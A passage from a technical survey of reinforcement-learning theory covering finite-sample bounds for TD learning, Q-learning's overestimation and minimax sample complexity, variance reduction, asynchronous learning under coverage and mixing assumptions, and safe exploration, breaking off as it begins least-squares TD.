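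When the estimates have nearly settled, the total variance of the noise at state s is at most about η times a discounted sum of one-step variances, γ²Var, along a trajectory that starts at s. Var is the variance of V(s′), the value of the next state. A crude bound allows every step to contribute 1/(1−γ)², and the discounted sum then reaches 1/(1−γ)³. For the true value function, the variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, and the Bellman equation gives the mean of γV(s′) as V(s) − r(s). Therefore

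γ²Var = γ²·E[V(s′)²] − (V(s) − r(s))² ≤ γ·E[V(s′)²] − V(s)² + 2/(1−γ).

Adding these inequalities along a trajectory with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on cancels the γV(s′)² term from each step against the −V² term from the next. The remaining terms contribute at most 2/(1−γ) per step, or 2/(1−γ)² in total, which is smaller than the crude bound by a factor on the order of the effective horizon.

The crude bound is loose because it allows every step to decide almost the whole return. If one step leads to a state worth nearly the maximum, almost all the states that can follow must also be worth nearly the maximum, so little uncertainty is left for the next step. In the starter machine, which is an extreme case, only the timing of the first successful press is uncertain, and the variance is zero after that. The discounted sum from the off state is 1.9, compared with the bound of 50.

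The estimates keep changing during learning, so the squares cancel only on average. The leftover fluctuations form a second martingale, to which Chen and colleagues also apply Freedman's inequality. The total variance of the original noise is then of order 1/((1−γ)³T), up to logarithmic factors. The error is about the square root of this, so T of order 1/((1−γ)³ε²) is enough for an error of ε.

### The theorem and its range

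The full theorem assumes that γ is at least 1/2, that the initial estimates lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and that the learning rates satisfy

1/(1 + c₁(1−γ)T/log²T) ≤ η_t ≤ 1/(1 + c₂(1−γ)t/log²T)

for small constants c₁ ≥ c₂ > 0. The lower limit is itself a valid constant rate, and the upper limit is a valid rescaled linear rate. For any ε up to 1/(1−γ) and any δ between 0 and 1, the final table is within ε of V^π in every state with probability at least 1−δ, provided that

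T ≥ c₃·log³T·log(ST/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²)

for a sufficiently large constant c₃. Each iteration uses S transitions, so the total is of order S/((1−γ)³ε²), apart from logarithms. The guarantee applies to the last table, with no averaging over iterations. The algorithm stores S numbers, compared with up to S² for an estimated transition matrix. Its sample complexity matches the best that any method can achieve up to logarithms, although plain Q-learning loses this property when there are several actions.

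Li and colleagues proved this rate in 2021, but only for ε below 1. At γ = 0.99, values can be as large as 100, so ε = 1 is one percent of that maximum and requires on the order of 10⁶ iterations. The newer theorem also covers ε = 10, where the leading term is 10⁴. This extension matters most when data are scarce and only a rough estimate is possible.

The logarithmic factors omitted from the leading term can be large. With 100 states, δ = 0.05, ε = 10 and γ = 0.99, they multiply it by about 300,000, so the theorem's condition requires about 3 × 10⁹ iterations even if c₃ is only 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting how the required number of iterations grows than for deciding when to stop. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 at the same ε multiplies the leading term by 1,000, or by 10,000 under the Azuma-Hoeffding bound.

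### Bounds that hold at every iteration

The theorem also requires the user to fix T in advance, since the learning rates depend on it. In practice, people often stop when the estimates seem to settle. A bound that fails with probability 5% at each fixed iteration can fail much more often at an iteration someone picked after looking at the data.

Bonnerjee and Ramdas (2026), in *A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms*, give the first data-dependent bounds for TD learning that hold at all iterations at once. They follow the squared distance Z_t between the learned parameters and the correct ones. For a table, the parameters are the values themselves. If g_t is the correction that the algorithm computes at iteration t, before multiplying it by η_t, then

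Z_t ≤ (1 − 2κη_t)Z_{t−1} + η_t²‖g_t‖² + noise.

The number κ is a known lower bound on the strength of the contraction, and the algorithm observes g_t, so only the noise remains to be bounded. One construction imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the noise at odds that are fair if its mean is zero. The probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Noise large enough to break the bound would bring the wealth to 1/α, so with probability at least 1−α, the bound holds at every iteration. A user can therefore stop as soon as the bound falls below the required squared error. When the values are stored in a table, the square root of the bound also limits the largest error in any entry, because one squared error cannot exceed the sum of all of them.

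Bonnerjee and Ramdas tested the bounds on FrozenLake, a game on a slippery four-by-four grid, using a policy that moves at random and γ = 0.9. Over 10 million iterations, the betting bound was the tightest of three constructions. After 10,000 iterations it was 52% smaller than a stitched bound, which combines simpler ones, and by the end it was 12% smaller. The learning rate was 2/(κ(t+1024)) with κ = 0.003. Its constant, 2/κ, is well above 1/κ, consistent with Chen and Maguluri's threshold. The guarantee requires a valid κ, a bound on the initial error and independent transitions. It does not cover data from a single trajectory, which Bonnerjee and Ramdas leave to future work.

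### Learning the distribution of returns

V^π is an average, and two policies with the same average return can differ in how often the return is very low. Distributional TD methods estimate the whole distribution of returns. Quantile TD stores m numbers per state, each of which should converge to the level below which a given fraction of returns falls. At each iteration the algorithm compares a stored number with m sampled targets, then raises it if too few targets lie below it and lowers it if too many do.

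Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on the error of the final iterate of synchronous quantile TD in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*. With m quantiles and T iterations, the error follows the familiar pattern in which a constant learning rate η leaves an error of order √η and the rate t^−a leaves one of order T^(−a/2). The rate c/(t+t₀) leaves an error of about √(m/T) if c exceeds a threshold proportional to m/(1−γ), so doubling the number of quantiles doubles the data needed for the same accuracy. In simulations with one state, seven quantiles and γ = 0.5, the mean squared error under the rate t^−0.75 fell at almost exactly the predicted speed.

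The proof again obtains a better bound by matching noise to contraction. Extreme quantiles are pulled less strongly towards their correct values, but their updates are also less noisy. These rates apply only once the estimates are close enough to their targets, and the bounds hold only after a burn-in period that depends on the process. Cheng and colleagues measure error against the best fixed point that m quantiles can represent, and the gap between this fixed point and the true distribution vanishes as m grows. *Categorical* TD instead fixes a grid of possible returns and learns their probabilities, and *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) bounds its error with high probability when the data come from a Markov chain.

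The quantile theorem also requires the rewards to have a smooth probability density. This excludes the starter machine, whose rewards are exactly 0 or 1. It also excludes any control problem whose stage cost is a fixed function of state and input, unless the measured cost includes suitable random noise.

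## How many samples Q-learning needs

TD learning with a simulator needs about S/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions. Q-learning draws the same kind of samples and can use similar learning rates, but its target uses the largest estimated action value in the next state. With two or more actions, this maximum multiplies the worst-case requirement by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

### Noise pushes the maximum upward

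Suppose two actions in some state are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. The larger estimate is 9 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 11 otherwise, so its average is 10.5. Researchers call this upward bias overestimation. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the bias is 0.56σ for two equally good actions, 1.03σ for four and 1.54σ for ten. The bias disappears when one action is clearly better. For example, errors of ±1 cannot reverse the order of two true values that differ by more than 2, so the larger estimate is right on average.

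The bias arises because the Bellman operator takes a maximum over table entries that contain random errors. An inflated value then enters the targets of every state that leads to it, where further maxima can add to the error. Evaluating a fixed policy involves no maximum, so errors of either sign enter the targets and tend to cancel.

Thrun and Schwartz described the problem in 1993, but for decades nobody knew how much extra data it costs.

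### From an exponential to the fourth power

Li and colleagues answered that question in a paper posted in 2021 and published in 2024. They also collected earlier bounds for synchronous Q-learning, including those from Even-Dar and Mansour, from Beck and Srikant's 2012 analysis of constant learning rates, and from Wainwright's analysis of the rescaled linear rate. The table omits logarithmic factors. Unless noted otherwise, each bound is also proportional to SA/ε².

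| Analysis | Learning rate | Growth with 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003 | 1/t | 2^(1/(1−γ)) times the fourth power |
| Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003 | 1/t^0.8 | fifth power, with SA/ε^2.5 |
| Beck and Srikant, 2012 | constant | fifth power, with (SA)²/ε² |
| Wainwright, 2019 | 1/(1+(1−γ)t) | fifth power |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | constant or rescaled linear | fourth power |

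A variant called speedy Q-learning had reached the fourth power in 2011, but it required twice the storage and computation. The new analysis showed that ordinary Q-learning does equally well.

Chen and colleagues give a short proof of the fifth power that shows where the looseness lies. Let Δ_t be the error of the table after t iterations, V_t the largest entry for each state, and P_t the matrix of sampled next states, now with one row per state-action pair. Then

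Δ_t = (1−η_t)Δ_{t−1} + γη_t P_t(V_{t−1} − V*) + γη_t(P_t − P)V*.

The last term is noise around the fixed table V*. With a constant rate η of about 1/((1−γ)T), the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds its weighted sum by about √η/(1−γ). The middle term feeds the existing error back into the table, multiplied by at most γ. In the worst case, this feedback amplifies the noise by a factor of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The final error is therefore at most about √η/(1−γ)², or 1/((1−γ)^2.5·√T). Setting this bound equal to ε gives T of order 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²).

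As in TD learning, using the variance of the noise instead of its range removes one power of 1/(1−γ) from the number of samples needed. The proof is harder for Q-learning because the maximum makes the recursion nonlinear, so errors no longer simply add up along a trajectory. Chen and colleagues use two fixed tables, Q⁺ and Q⁻, which enclose the learned one. Q⁺ solves a modified Bellman equation that adds a small constant reward and, at every pair, shifts the transition probabilities slightly towards more valuable states. The shift raises the expected next value by about √ρ standard deviations, where ρ is about 1/((1−γ)T). Together, the shift and the added reward are just large enough to outweigh the accumulated noise of Q-learning, so any excess of the learned table over Q⁺ decays like an initial error. Q⁺ exceeds Q* by only about √(ρ/(1−γ)³), which equals 1/((1−γ)²√T), and Q⁻ bounds errors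 in the other direction. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as the fourth power of 1/(1−γ).

The resulting theorem has the same conditions on γ and the initial table as the sharp TD theorem, and it covers every ε up to 1/(1−γ). The earlier theorem's bound scaled as ε^−2 only up to ε = 1 and as 1/ε above that, so at ε = 10 the new leading term is a tenth of the old one.

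Underestimation is a smaller problem. The Q-learning table never falls below the table that TD learning for an optimal policy would produce from the same samples and initial table, because each Q-learning update uses the largest entry, while TD learning uses the entry for the optimal action. The downward error of Q-learning is therefore at most about 1/((1−γ)^1.5·√T), so the number of samples needed to control it grows as the third power of 1/(1−γ), and only the upward error can require the fourth power.

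### A process on which Q-learning is slow

In Wainwright's experiments, the number of samples ordinary Q-learning needed seemed to grow as the fourth power of 1/(1−γ), but the experiments could not rule out a better rate. Li and colleagues proved that ordinary Q-learning cannot do better in the worst case, using a four-state process with transition probability p = (4γ−1)/(3γ), or 0.963 at γ = 0.9.

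| State | Actions | Reward and next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one | reward 0, stays forever | 0 |
| 1 | two, identical | reward 1, stays with probability p, otherwise moves to 0 | 3/(4(1−γ)) |
| 2 | one | the same as state 1 | 3/(4(1−γ)) |
| 3 | one | reward 1, stays forever | 1/(1−γ) |

States 1 and 2 differ only in that state 1 offers the same action twice. We can roughly estimate the effect for a small constant learning rate η. Let D be the difference between the two estimates in state 1. Both targets use the same largest entry but separate samples, so each update multiplies D by 1−η and adds η times fresh noise with standard deviation of order 1/√(1−γ). In the long run, D is typically of order √(η/(1−γ)).

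The larger estimate exceeds the average of the two by |D|/2. Because state 1 usually leads back to itself, this excess enters nearly every target, and the feedback multiplies it by 1/(1−γp), which is 3/(4(1−γ)), so the total bias is of order √η/(1−γ)^1.5. A smaller η reduces the bias, but if η is far below 1/((1−γ)T), T iterations are too few to remove the initial error. With η at that limit, the bias is of order 1/((1−γ)²√T), so reducing the error to ε takes about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) iterations.

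At γ = 0.9, both states have a true value of 7.5. With η = 0.01, the estimate for state 2 settles around 7.5 and fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The estimate for state 1 settles around 7.9, which is about 0.4 too high, and fluctuates slightly less. Running the algorithm longer at the same learning rate does not remove this bias.

The full proof must rule out every constant rate and every rescaled linear rate. It splits the mean squared error into squared bias and variance. If the rates are too small, state 2 keeps too much of its initial error, and if they are too large, its estimate varies too much. For rates in between, which include those that give the best upper bound, the proof tracks the overestimation in state 1. State 3 has no randomness and simplifies the calculations. The theorem assumes that γ is at least 3/4, that the table starts at zero, and that T is at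 least of order 1/(1−γ)². Chen and colleagues note that the theorem concerns the mean squared error and does not establish a matching high-probability bound for every ε up to 1/(1−γ).

The theorem also concerns the accuracy of the values, not the quality of the policy. The two actions in state 1 are identical and every other state has only one action, so every policy is optimal, even one derived from a Q-table that greatly overestimates the values. The example therefore does not prove that Q-learning needs this much data to find a good policy.

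### What no algorithm can avoid

A minimax lower bound gives the number of samples that even the best algorithm needs on the hardest process of a given size. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012), the conference version of their 2013 paper on minimax bounds, gives a lower bound of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. In the hard processes behind this bound, each action in a starting state leads to its own looping state, which gives a reward of 1 per step. At each step, the process stays in the looping state with probability p and otherwise moves permanently to a state with zero reward.

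The power of three comes from how sensitive the value is to p. The looping state is worth 1/(1−γp), and a small change in p changes this value by about 1/(1−γ)² times as much. Estimating the value to within ε therefore requires knowing p to within about (1−γ)²ε. Each sample shows only whether the process stayed or left. Since leaving is rare, a sample has a variance of only about 1−γ, and the number of samples needed is the variance divided by the square of the required precision:

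(1−γ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) = 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

With γ = 0.9 and the same p as in the four-state process, about 90 samples of one looping state reduce the standard error of its estimated value to 1. At γ = 0.99, the same precision takes about 100,000 samples. The chance of leaving the state is then 0.0034 per step, so the process leaves after about 300 steps on average, and it never returns. The state's value is still 75, three quarters of the largest possible return, because rewards 300 steps ahead are heavily discounted.

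The original proof has gaps. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) object that the proof treats the samples of one pair as uninformative about the others, although a single unknown p determines all the values in its processes. The proof also assumes that errors at different pairs are independent once the sample counts are known, which can fail if an algorithm chooses its next sample based on earlier ones. The rate still holds, because a 2020 result by Feng and colleagues gives SA·log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) even for algorithms that sample adaptively.

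For algorithms that fix their sample counts in advance, Zurek and Chen prove a new lower bound that includes the factor log(SA/δ). In the processes they use for the proof, the algorithm has to find one slightly better action. With S = 100, A = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, each of 99 rewarding states has a safe action that keeps the process there with probability 0.905 and three other actions that do so with probability 0.9. For one of these 297 other state-action pairs, the probability is instead 0.91. The bound concerns the return of the learned policy, so it applies even to algorithms that never estimate values.

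The model-based method matches the lower bound. Azar and colleagues proved this for estimating Q* when ε is below 1, using the variance argument that later gave the sharp TD bound. Later work extended the range of ε for finding a near-optimal policy. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, Azar and colleagues' 2013 theorem covers losses up to 0.32, the 2019 theorem of Agarwal, Kakade and Yang covers losses up to 3.2, and Zurek and Chen's theorem covers the full range up to 10, with a logarithmic factor of only log(SA/δ).

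The upper and lower bounds match only if constants are ignored, and the constants are far apart. In the example with 297 candidate pairs and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a policy loss of 1/27 takes at least 29,000 transitions by the lower bound, while Zurek and Chen's upper bound is about 5 × 10¹².

### Reducing the noise

Q-learning can also reach the third power if a modified update removes most of the noise. Wainwright (2019), in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, borrowed a technique from stochastic optimisation. The algorithm runs in epochs, and each epoch begins by fixing the current table as a reference Q̄. It draws N samples per pair and averages the targets they give for Q̄, which yields a good estimate of TQ̄, the exact Bellman update of the reference. Each later iteration draws one new sample per pair and computes

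Q ← (1−η)Q + η[target for Q − target for Q̄ + averaged target for Q̄].

The first two targets use the same sampled next state, so most of their noise cancels. The remaining noise is proportional to the distance between Q and Q̄.

Suppose the current values for the starter machine are exactly right, 5 for on and 2.5 for off, and the reference values are 4.8 and 2.4. In ordinary Q-learning, the target for a press in the off state is then 4 or 2, as before. The new update takes the difference between the targets computed from the current and reference values, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if the machine starts and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if it does not. It adds this difference to the exact update of the reference, 2.4, so the target is 2.56 or 2.48. The average is still 2.5, but the standard deviation is 25 times smaller than in ordinary Q-learning. The averaged target adds an error that stays fixed throughout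 the epoch and shrinks as N grows.

Wainwright uses the rescaled linear rate and about 1/(1−γ)³ iterations per epoch, which is enough to halve the error. The averaging sample size N is about 4^m/(1−γ)² in epoch m. It quadruples each epoch because halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples. Starting from a table of zeros, whose error can be of order 1/(1−γ), the algorithm reaches error ε when 2^m is about 1/((1−γ)ε). The last averaging sample size is then of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which is no better than ordinary Q-learning.

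Analyzing the algorithm in two stages removes the extra power of 1/(1−γ). The first stage reaches an error of 1/√(1−γ), which takes only about 1/(1−γ)³ samples per pair by the bound just given. In the second stage, 2^m only has to reach 1/(ε√(1−γ)), and the averaging samples add up to about 1/((1−γ)³ε²). In Wainwright's simulations, the variance-reduced and ordinary algorithms converged at similar speeds at γ = 0.5, but the variance-reduced one had a visible advantage at γ = 0.85.

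This guarantee is optimal, up to logarithms, only for ε up to about 1. The first stage and the epochs need about 1/(1−γ)³ samples per pair, however large ε is. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the minimax rate is 10⁴ samples per pair, but the variance-reduced algorithm still uses about 10⁶. Model-based planning has no such restriction, but it stores up to S²A estimated probabilities, while variance-reduced Q-learning stores a few tables of SA numbers.

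Chen and colleagues consider it an important open question whether any model-free method can avoid this trade-off by being statistically optimal in every regime while keeping its memory advantage. Double Q-learning, a popular remedy for overestimation, uses separate tables to choose an action and to value it. Li and colleagues write that it is unclear whether double Q-learning provably needs fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning.

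### The rates in numbers

For S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 1, the leading terms, without constants or logarithms, are as follows.

| Method | Leading term | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, older analyses | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 4 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Q-learning, tight rate | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning and model-based planning | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 4 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁸ |

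The rate in the last row is also the minimax rate. If a plant produced one transition per second, collecting the samples in the last two rows would take 46 days and 5 days at γ = 0.9, and about 1,300 years and 13 years at γ = 0.99.

The full theorems give much larger totals. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the theorem for ordinary Q-learning gives 6 × 10¹³ transitions once its logarithms are included, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. The older, cruder argument for phased Q-learning guarantees the same table error with 2.5 × 10⁹ transitions, so its bound is more useful at this problem size.

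An accurate table does not guarantee an equally accurate policy, because a table error of ε can lower the policy's return by 2ε/(1−γ). Guaranteeing a policy loss of at most 1 through Q-learning therefore requires a table error of at most 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99, which multiplies the leading terms for Q-learning by 400 and 40,000. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts variance-reduced Q-learning to bound policy loss by lengthening only the final epoch. Zurek and Chen's theorem for model-based planning avoids the conversion, because the same samples guarantee both a table error and a policy loss of at most ε. For a policy loss of at most 1, it requires 6.4 × 10⁹ transitions at γ = 0.9, about a sixth of the number from the older model-based argument. At γ = 0.99 it requires 6.4 × 10¹², compared with about 5 × 10¹⁶ from the older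 argument.

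## Learning from one trajectory: coverage and mixing

On a running plant, Q-learning is asynchronous, meaning that it updates only the state-action pair just visited. Each transition starts where the last one ended, so the samples are not independent. How fast Q-learning learns depends on how often the trajectory returns to each pair under the behaviour policy.

### Visit frequency and mixing time

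The bounds describe the trajectory by two numbers. The first is the minimum visit frequency, μ_min, which is the long-run frequency of the least visited state-action pair and is the same quantity as ρ in the 1998 argument. The frequencies of all SA pairs add up to 1, so μ_min is at most 1/(SA), and it equals 1/(SA) only if the trajectory visits every pair equally often. For the starter machine under the coin-flip policy, μ_min is 0.1, below the maximum of 0.25. The second number is the mixing time, t_mix, with the threshold of 1/4 given earlier.

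Good coverage does not imply fast mixing. Suppose a plant has 400 state-action pairs, split equally between two operating modes. Each step leads to a random pair in the same mode, except that once in 10,000 steps on average the plant switches to the other mode. Every pair has a long-run frequency of 1/400, which is the best possible coverage. But the mixing time is about 3,500 steps, and a record of a few thousand steps may miss half the pairs.

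A low μ_min slows learning because an entry improves only when the trajectory visits its pair. Chen and Maguluri show that an average asynchronous update with learning rate η multiplies the sup-norm error by at most 1 − ημ_min(1−γ), compared with 1 − η(1−γ) for a synchronous update. With equal visits to 400 pairs, asynchronous learning is 400 times slower per update, but each update uses one transition instead of 400. Their general theorem gives a bound proportional to 1/μ_min³, even for independent samples, because it covers many algorithms and does not use Q-learning's specific structure.

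### The main term and the one-off cost

A sharper analysis removes two of those three powers. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, assume that the trajectory is uniformly ergodic, which means that the probabilities of later pairs approach the stationary distribution geometrically from every starting pair. With a suitable constant learning rate, the number of transitions that suffices for a sup-norm error of ε is then, up to logarithms,

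1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ)).

The first term is the older synchronous rate with 1/μ_min in place of SA, and it grows as ε shrinks. The second term, which hardly depends on ε, covers the samples needed before the visit counts resemble the stationary distribution, a wait that happens only once. Qu and Wierman's bound, also from 2020, had multiplied the whole requirement by the mixing time. The 1998 method of keeping only widely spaced transitions raised the requirement similarly.

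In their later paper on the synchronous rate, Li and colleagues reduced the fifth power in the main term to the fourth, for ε up to 1. They call the second term a burn-in time, after which the asynchronous algorithm behaves like the synchronous one. Chen and colleagues also rely on this correspondence. Over a long enough window, the trajectory very probably visits every state-action pair often enough for the synchronous analysis to apply.

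That left the factor 1/(1−γ) in the one-off cost. It looks natural, because each target contains the estimate for the next state, which may itself still be waiting for a correction. Removing the initial error takes a chain of such corrections about as long as the effective horizon. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, follows these chains backwards in time and proves that the waits do not multiply by the horizon. The bound becomes

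1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁴ε²) + h,

where h is the largest expected time to get from one pair to another when the trajectory runs in reverse. Apart from logarithms, h is never more than t_mix/μ_min, and it can be far smaller. For the plant with two modes, h is about 10,400 steps: 10,000 to change mode and 400 to find the right pair. At γ = 0.9 the leading terms for this plant are as follows.

| Analysis | Main term, ε = 1 | Main term, ε = 0.1 | One-off cost |
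|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and Wierman, 2020 | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | included |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 4 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| Peng, 2026 | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁴ |

Peng's theorem also covers trajectories that follow a fixed cycle, such as a system that alternates strictly between two states. Such a system visits both states regularly but never mixes, so the earlier bounds do not apply.

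Poor coverage increases the number of transitions required more than slow mixing does. With 400 equally visited pairs, μ_min is 1/400 and the main term at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 is 4 × 10⁶ transitions, the same as in the synchronous case. If the trajectory visits one of those pairs only once in a million steps, the main term rises to 10¹⁰, or 2,500 times as many. At one transition per second, that is about 320 years instead of 46 days. The main term amounts to about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) visits to every pair, here 10,000, so the rarest pair determines the total. The other 399 entries may be accurate long before then.

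Ordinary Q-learning cannot avoid this dependence in the worst case. Peng extends the four-state lower bound for synchronous learning to trajectories and obtains a matching mean squared error when T is large. Variance reduction lowers the exponent of the horizon in the main term from four to three, as it does with a simulator, but the factor 1/μ_min remains.

The theorems also require a learning rate tuned to quantities that an operator does not know. Peng avoids this by counting visits in the first half of the data, setting a constant learning rate from the smallest count, and running Q-learning from a table of zeros on the second half. The resulting guarantee has the same convergence rate, but its constants are very conservative. For 400 equally visited state-action pairs at γ = 0.9, the rule leaves the learning rate at its cap of 0.1 until the first half exceeds about 7 × 10¹¹ transitions.

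### Data from the policy being learned

So far the behaviour policy has been fixed. In practice most programs act on their current table, with some randomness for exploration, so the visit frequencies change as the table does. Many analyses of this case assumed that every policy the program might use mixes quickly and visits every state with at least some fixed frequency. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, assume only that some policy, which the program need never use, can take the system from any state to any other. They also show that a weaker condition would not be enough, because if the trajectory never returns to some state, that state's entry can stay wrong for ever, whatever the learning rate.

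The algorithm picks an action uniformly at random with a fixed probability e. Otherwise it draws from a softmax distribution, which favours actions with larger Q-table entries and becomes nearly greedy at low temperature. Every action therefore has probability at least λ = e/A in every state, where A is the number of actions. The number of samples needed for an expected error of ε grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, as it does with a fixed behaviour policy.

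The dependence on the exploration parameter λ is much worse. Let r be the number of steps within which the assumed policy, if allowed to pause, can take the system from any state to any other. The leading term of the bound grows like λ^−(4r+2). In the starter machine r is 1, so halving λ multiplies the bound by 64. If r is 10, halving λ multiplies it by about 4 × 10¹². Part of this growth reflects a real difficulty. Reaching a state may take ten actions in a row that rank last in the current table, and with λ = 0.05 that happens about once in 10¹³ attempts.

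More exploration speeds up learning but makes the policy in use worse. Nanda and Chen bound the loss of the exploring policy itself, and even with a perfect table their bound includes a term of about 3.5e/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, this term is 35, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the term to 1 requires e below 0.3%. Lowering e that far from 10% multiplies the leading term of the sample bound by more than a billion, even when r is 1.

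The obvious compromise is to explore less as the table improves. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, analyse such schedules, under which μ_min may fall to zero and the mixing time may grow without limit. They bound both the error of the table and the regret. Regret is the sum, over all steps, of 1−γ times the gap between the optimal value of the current state and the return the program can expect from there. If regret grows in proportion to the number of steps N, the program's average performance never approaches the optimum.

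Their first schedule chooses actions by softmax alone, with a slowly falling temperature. Its regret bound depends on the gap in value between the best action and the next best. In the starter machine the smallest gap is 0.5, in the off state, and the slowest regret growth the theorem can guarantee is about N^0.994 over N steps. Ignoring constants, that is only 8% below N after a million steps.

Adding uniformly random actions with a slowly decreasing probability gives a regret bound close to N^0.9 for any gap, the first sublinear bound for Q-learning with its ordinary update. Under this bound, cutting the average regret per step tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times as many steps, compared with 100 times for methods that add a bonus to rarely tried actions, whose regret grows as √N. The probability of a random action falls roughly as n^−0.1, so random actions still make up about a quarter of all choices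 after a million steps and a tenth after ten billion.

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and usually trains it on samples of past transitions. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) gives error bounds that do not assume these transitions are independent. The bounds assume a bounded state space and a stationary trajectory from a fixed behaviour policy, with dependence that decays exponentially over time. They also assume that the data distribution is not too different from the distributions the learned policies produce, and that applying the Bellman operator to any network in the class gives a function that such networks can approximate well. Dependence slows convergence. For a target function with smoothness 1 and intrinsic dimension 2, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with 16 times for independent samples.

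They also measured dependence in three standard test environments. In CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, dependence along the trajectory faded much more slowly than in the other two, and an exponential model fitted less clearly. Dependence in the training batches did decay roughly exponentially, because of how the researchers sampled them.

### What coverage requires of a plant

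For a physical system, a positive μ_min is a strong condition on the loop that collects the data. For example, suppose the behaviour policy for the scalar system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) picks u at random from −1, 0 and 1. Starting from x = 0, the state takes three steps on average to reach |x| ≥ 2. No available input can then bring it back, because each step doubles the deviation and the input removes at most 1. The trajectory therefore visits the region near the target only a few times. It has no stationary distribution, so none of the bounds apply.

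Some mechanism for bringing the system back must therefore exist before learning starts. Suppose the deviation can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. The action "correct" returns it to 1, and "do nothing" doubles it. At 128 a safety system shuts the plant down and an operator restarts it at 1. With these restarts, the trajectory has a stationary distribution that covers all 14 state-action pairs. The rarest pair is doing nothing at 64, and every visit to it causes a shutdown.

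A cautious behaviour policy that corrects 90% of the time makes μ_min about 9 × 10⁻⁸. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the main term is then 1.1 × 10¹¹ transitions, or about 3,500 years at one per second. A policy that chooses by coin flip raises μ_min to about 1/254 and shortens this to 29 days. Both policies shut the plant down about 10,000 times, because the main term implies that many visits to every pair. More exploration therefore shortens the time between shutdowns without reducing their number. This plant has no randomness, and an algorithm that used this could learn from far fewer visits, but the theorems also cover noisy systems and their bounds are no smaller for a deterministic one.

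The same drawback appears in a milder form in the starter machine example. The coin-flip operator keeps switching off a machine that is running well and earns a reward on a tenth of the steps, while the best policy earns one on every step once the machine is on.

Researchers on safe exploration have objected to the assumption for this reason. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration was done. Its algorithm explores only with policies from a set guaranteed to be safe, so the result may be suboptimal. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that some guarantees need only that the agent can leave every state and reach the states where an optimal policy operates. A wrecked plant does not meet even this weaker condition, because the agent cannot leave the wrecked state.

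*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents negative results for learners in general environments without ergodicity and proposes leaving exploration to a mentor. On a plant, the mentor could be a trained operator or an existing controller.

Data from a good controller rarely include bad actions, so μ_min is close to zero. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) handles such data by lowering the estimates of rarely visited pairs, so that the learned policy tends to avoid them. The data then sometimes need to cover only part of the table, which helps most when they come from a near-expert. As with the 1998 deletion of rare pairs, the drawback is a lack of information about recovery from large deviations.

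Even full coverage describes only the loop that collected the data, and a learned policy forms a different loop. The coin-flip policy on the plant with restarts satisfies every assumption of the trajectory bounds, because it corrects half the time and an operator restarts the plant after each shutdown. But if the learned policy always does nothing, the same plant goes from a deviation of 1 to a shutdown in seven steps.

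## Least-squares temporal-difference learning and policy iteration

The guarantees so far apply to tables with one entry per state or state-action pair. A system such as x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) has infinitely many states, and a trajectory may never visit the same one twice. Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) describes each state by d numbers, called features, and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them, so data from one state also improve the estimates for others. The error bounds depend on d instead of the number of states S, and one of them holds even if the trajectory never returns to any state.

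### Solving for the weights

Let φ(s) be the vector of features of state s and α the vector of weights, so that the estimated value is φ(s)ᵀα. The data are a trajectory X₁, X₂, … that follows the policy π, with rewards r₁, r₂, …. LSTD picks the weights for which

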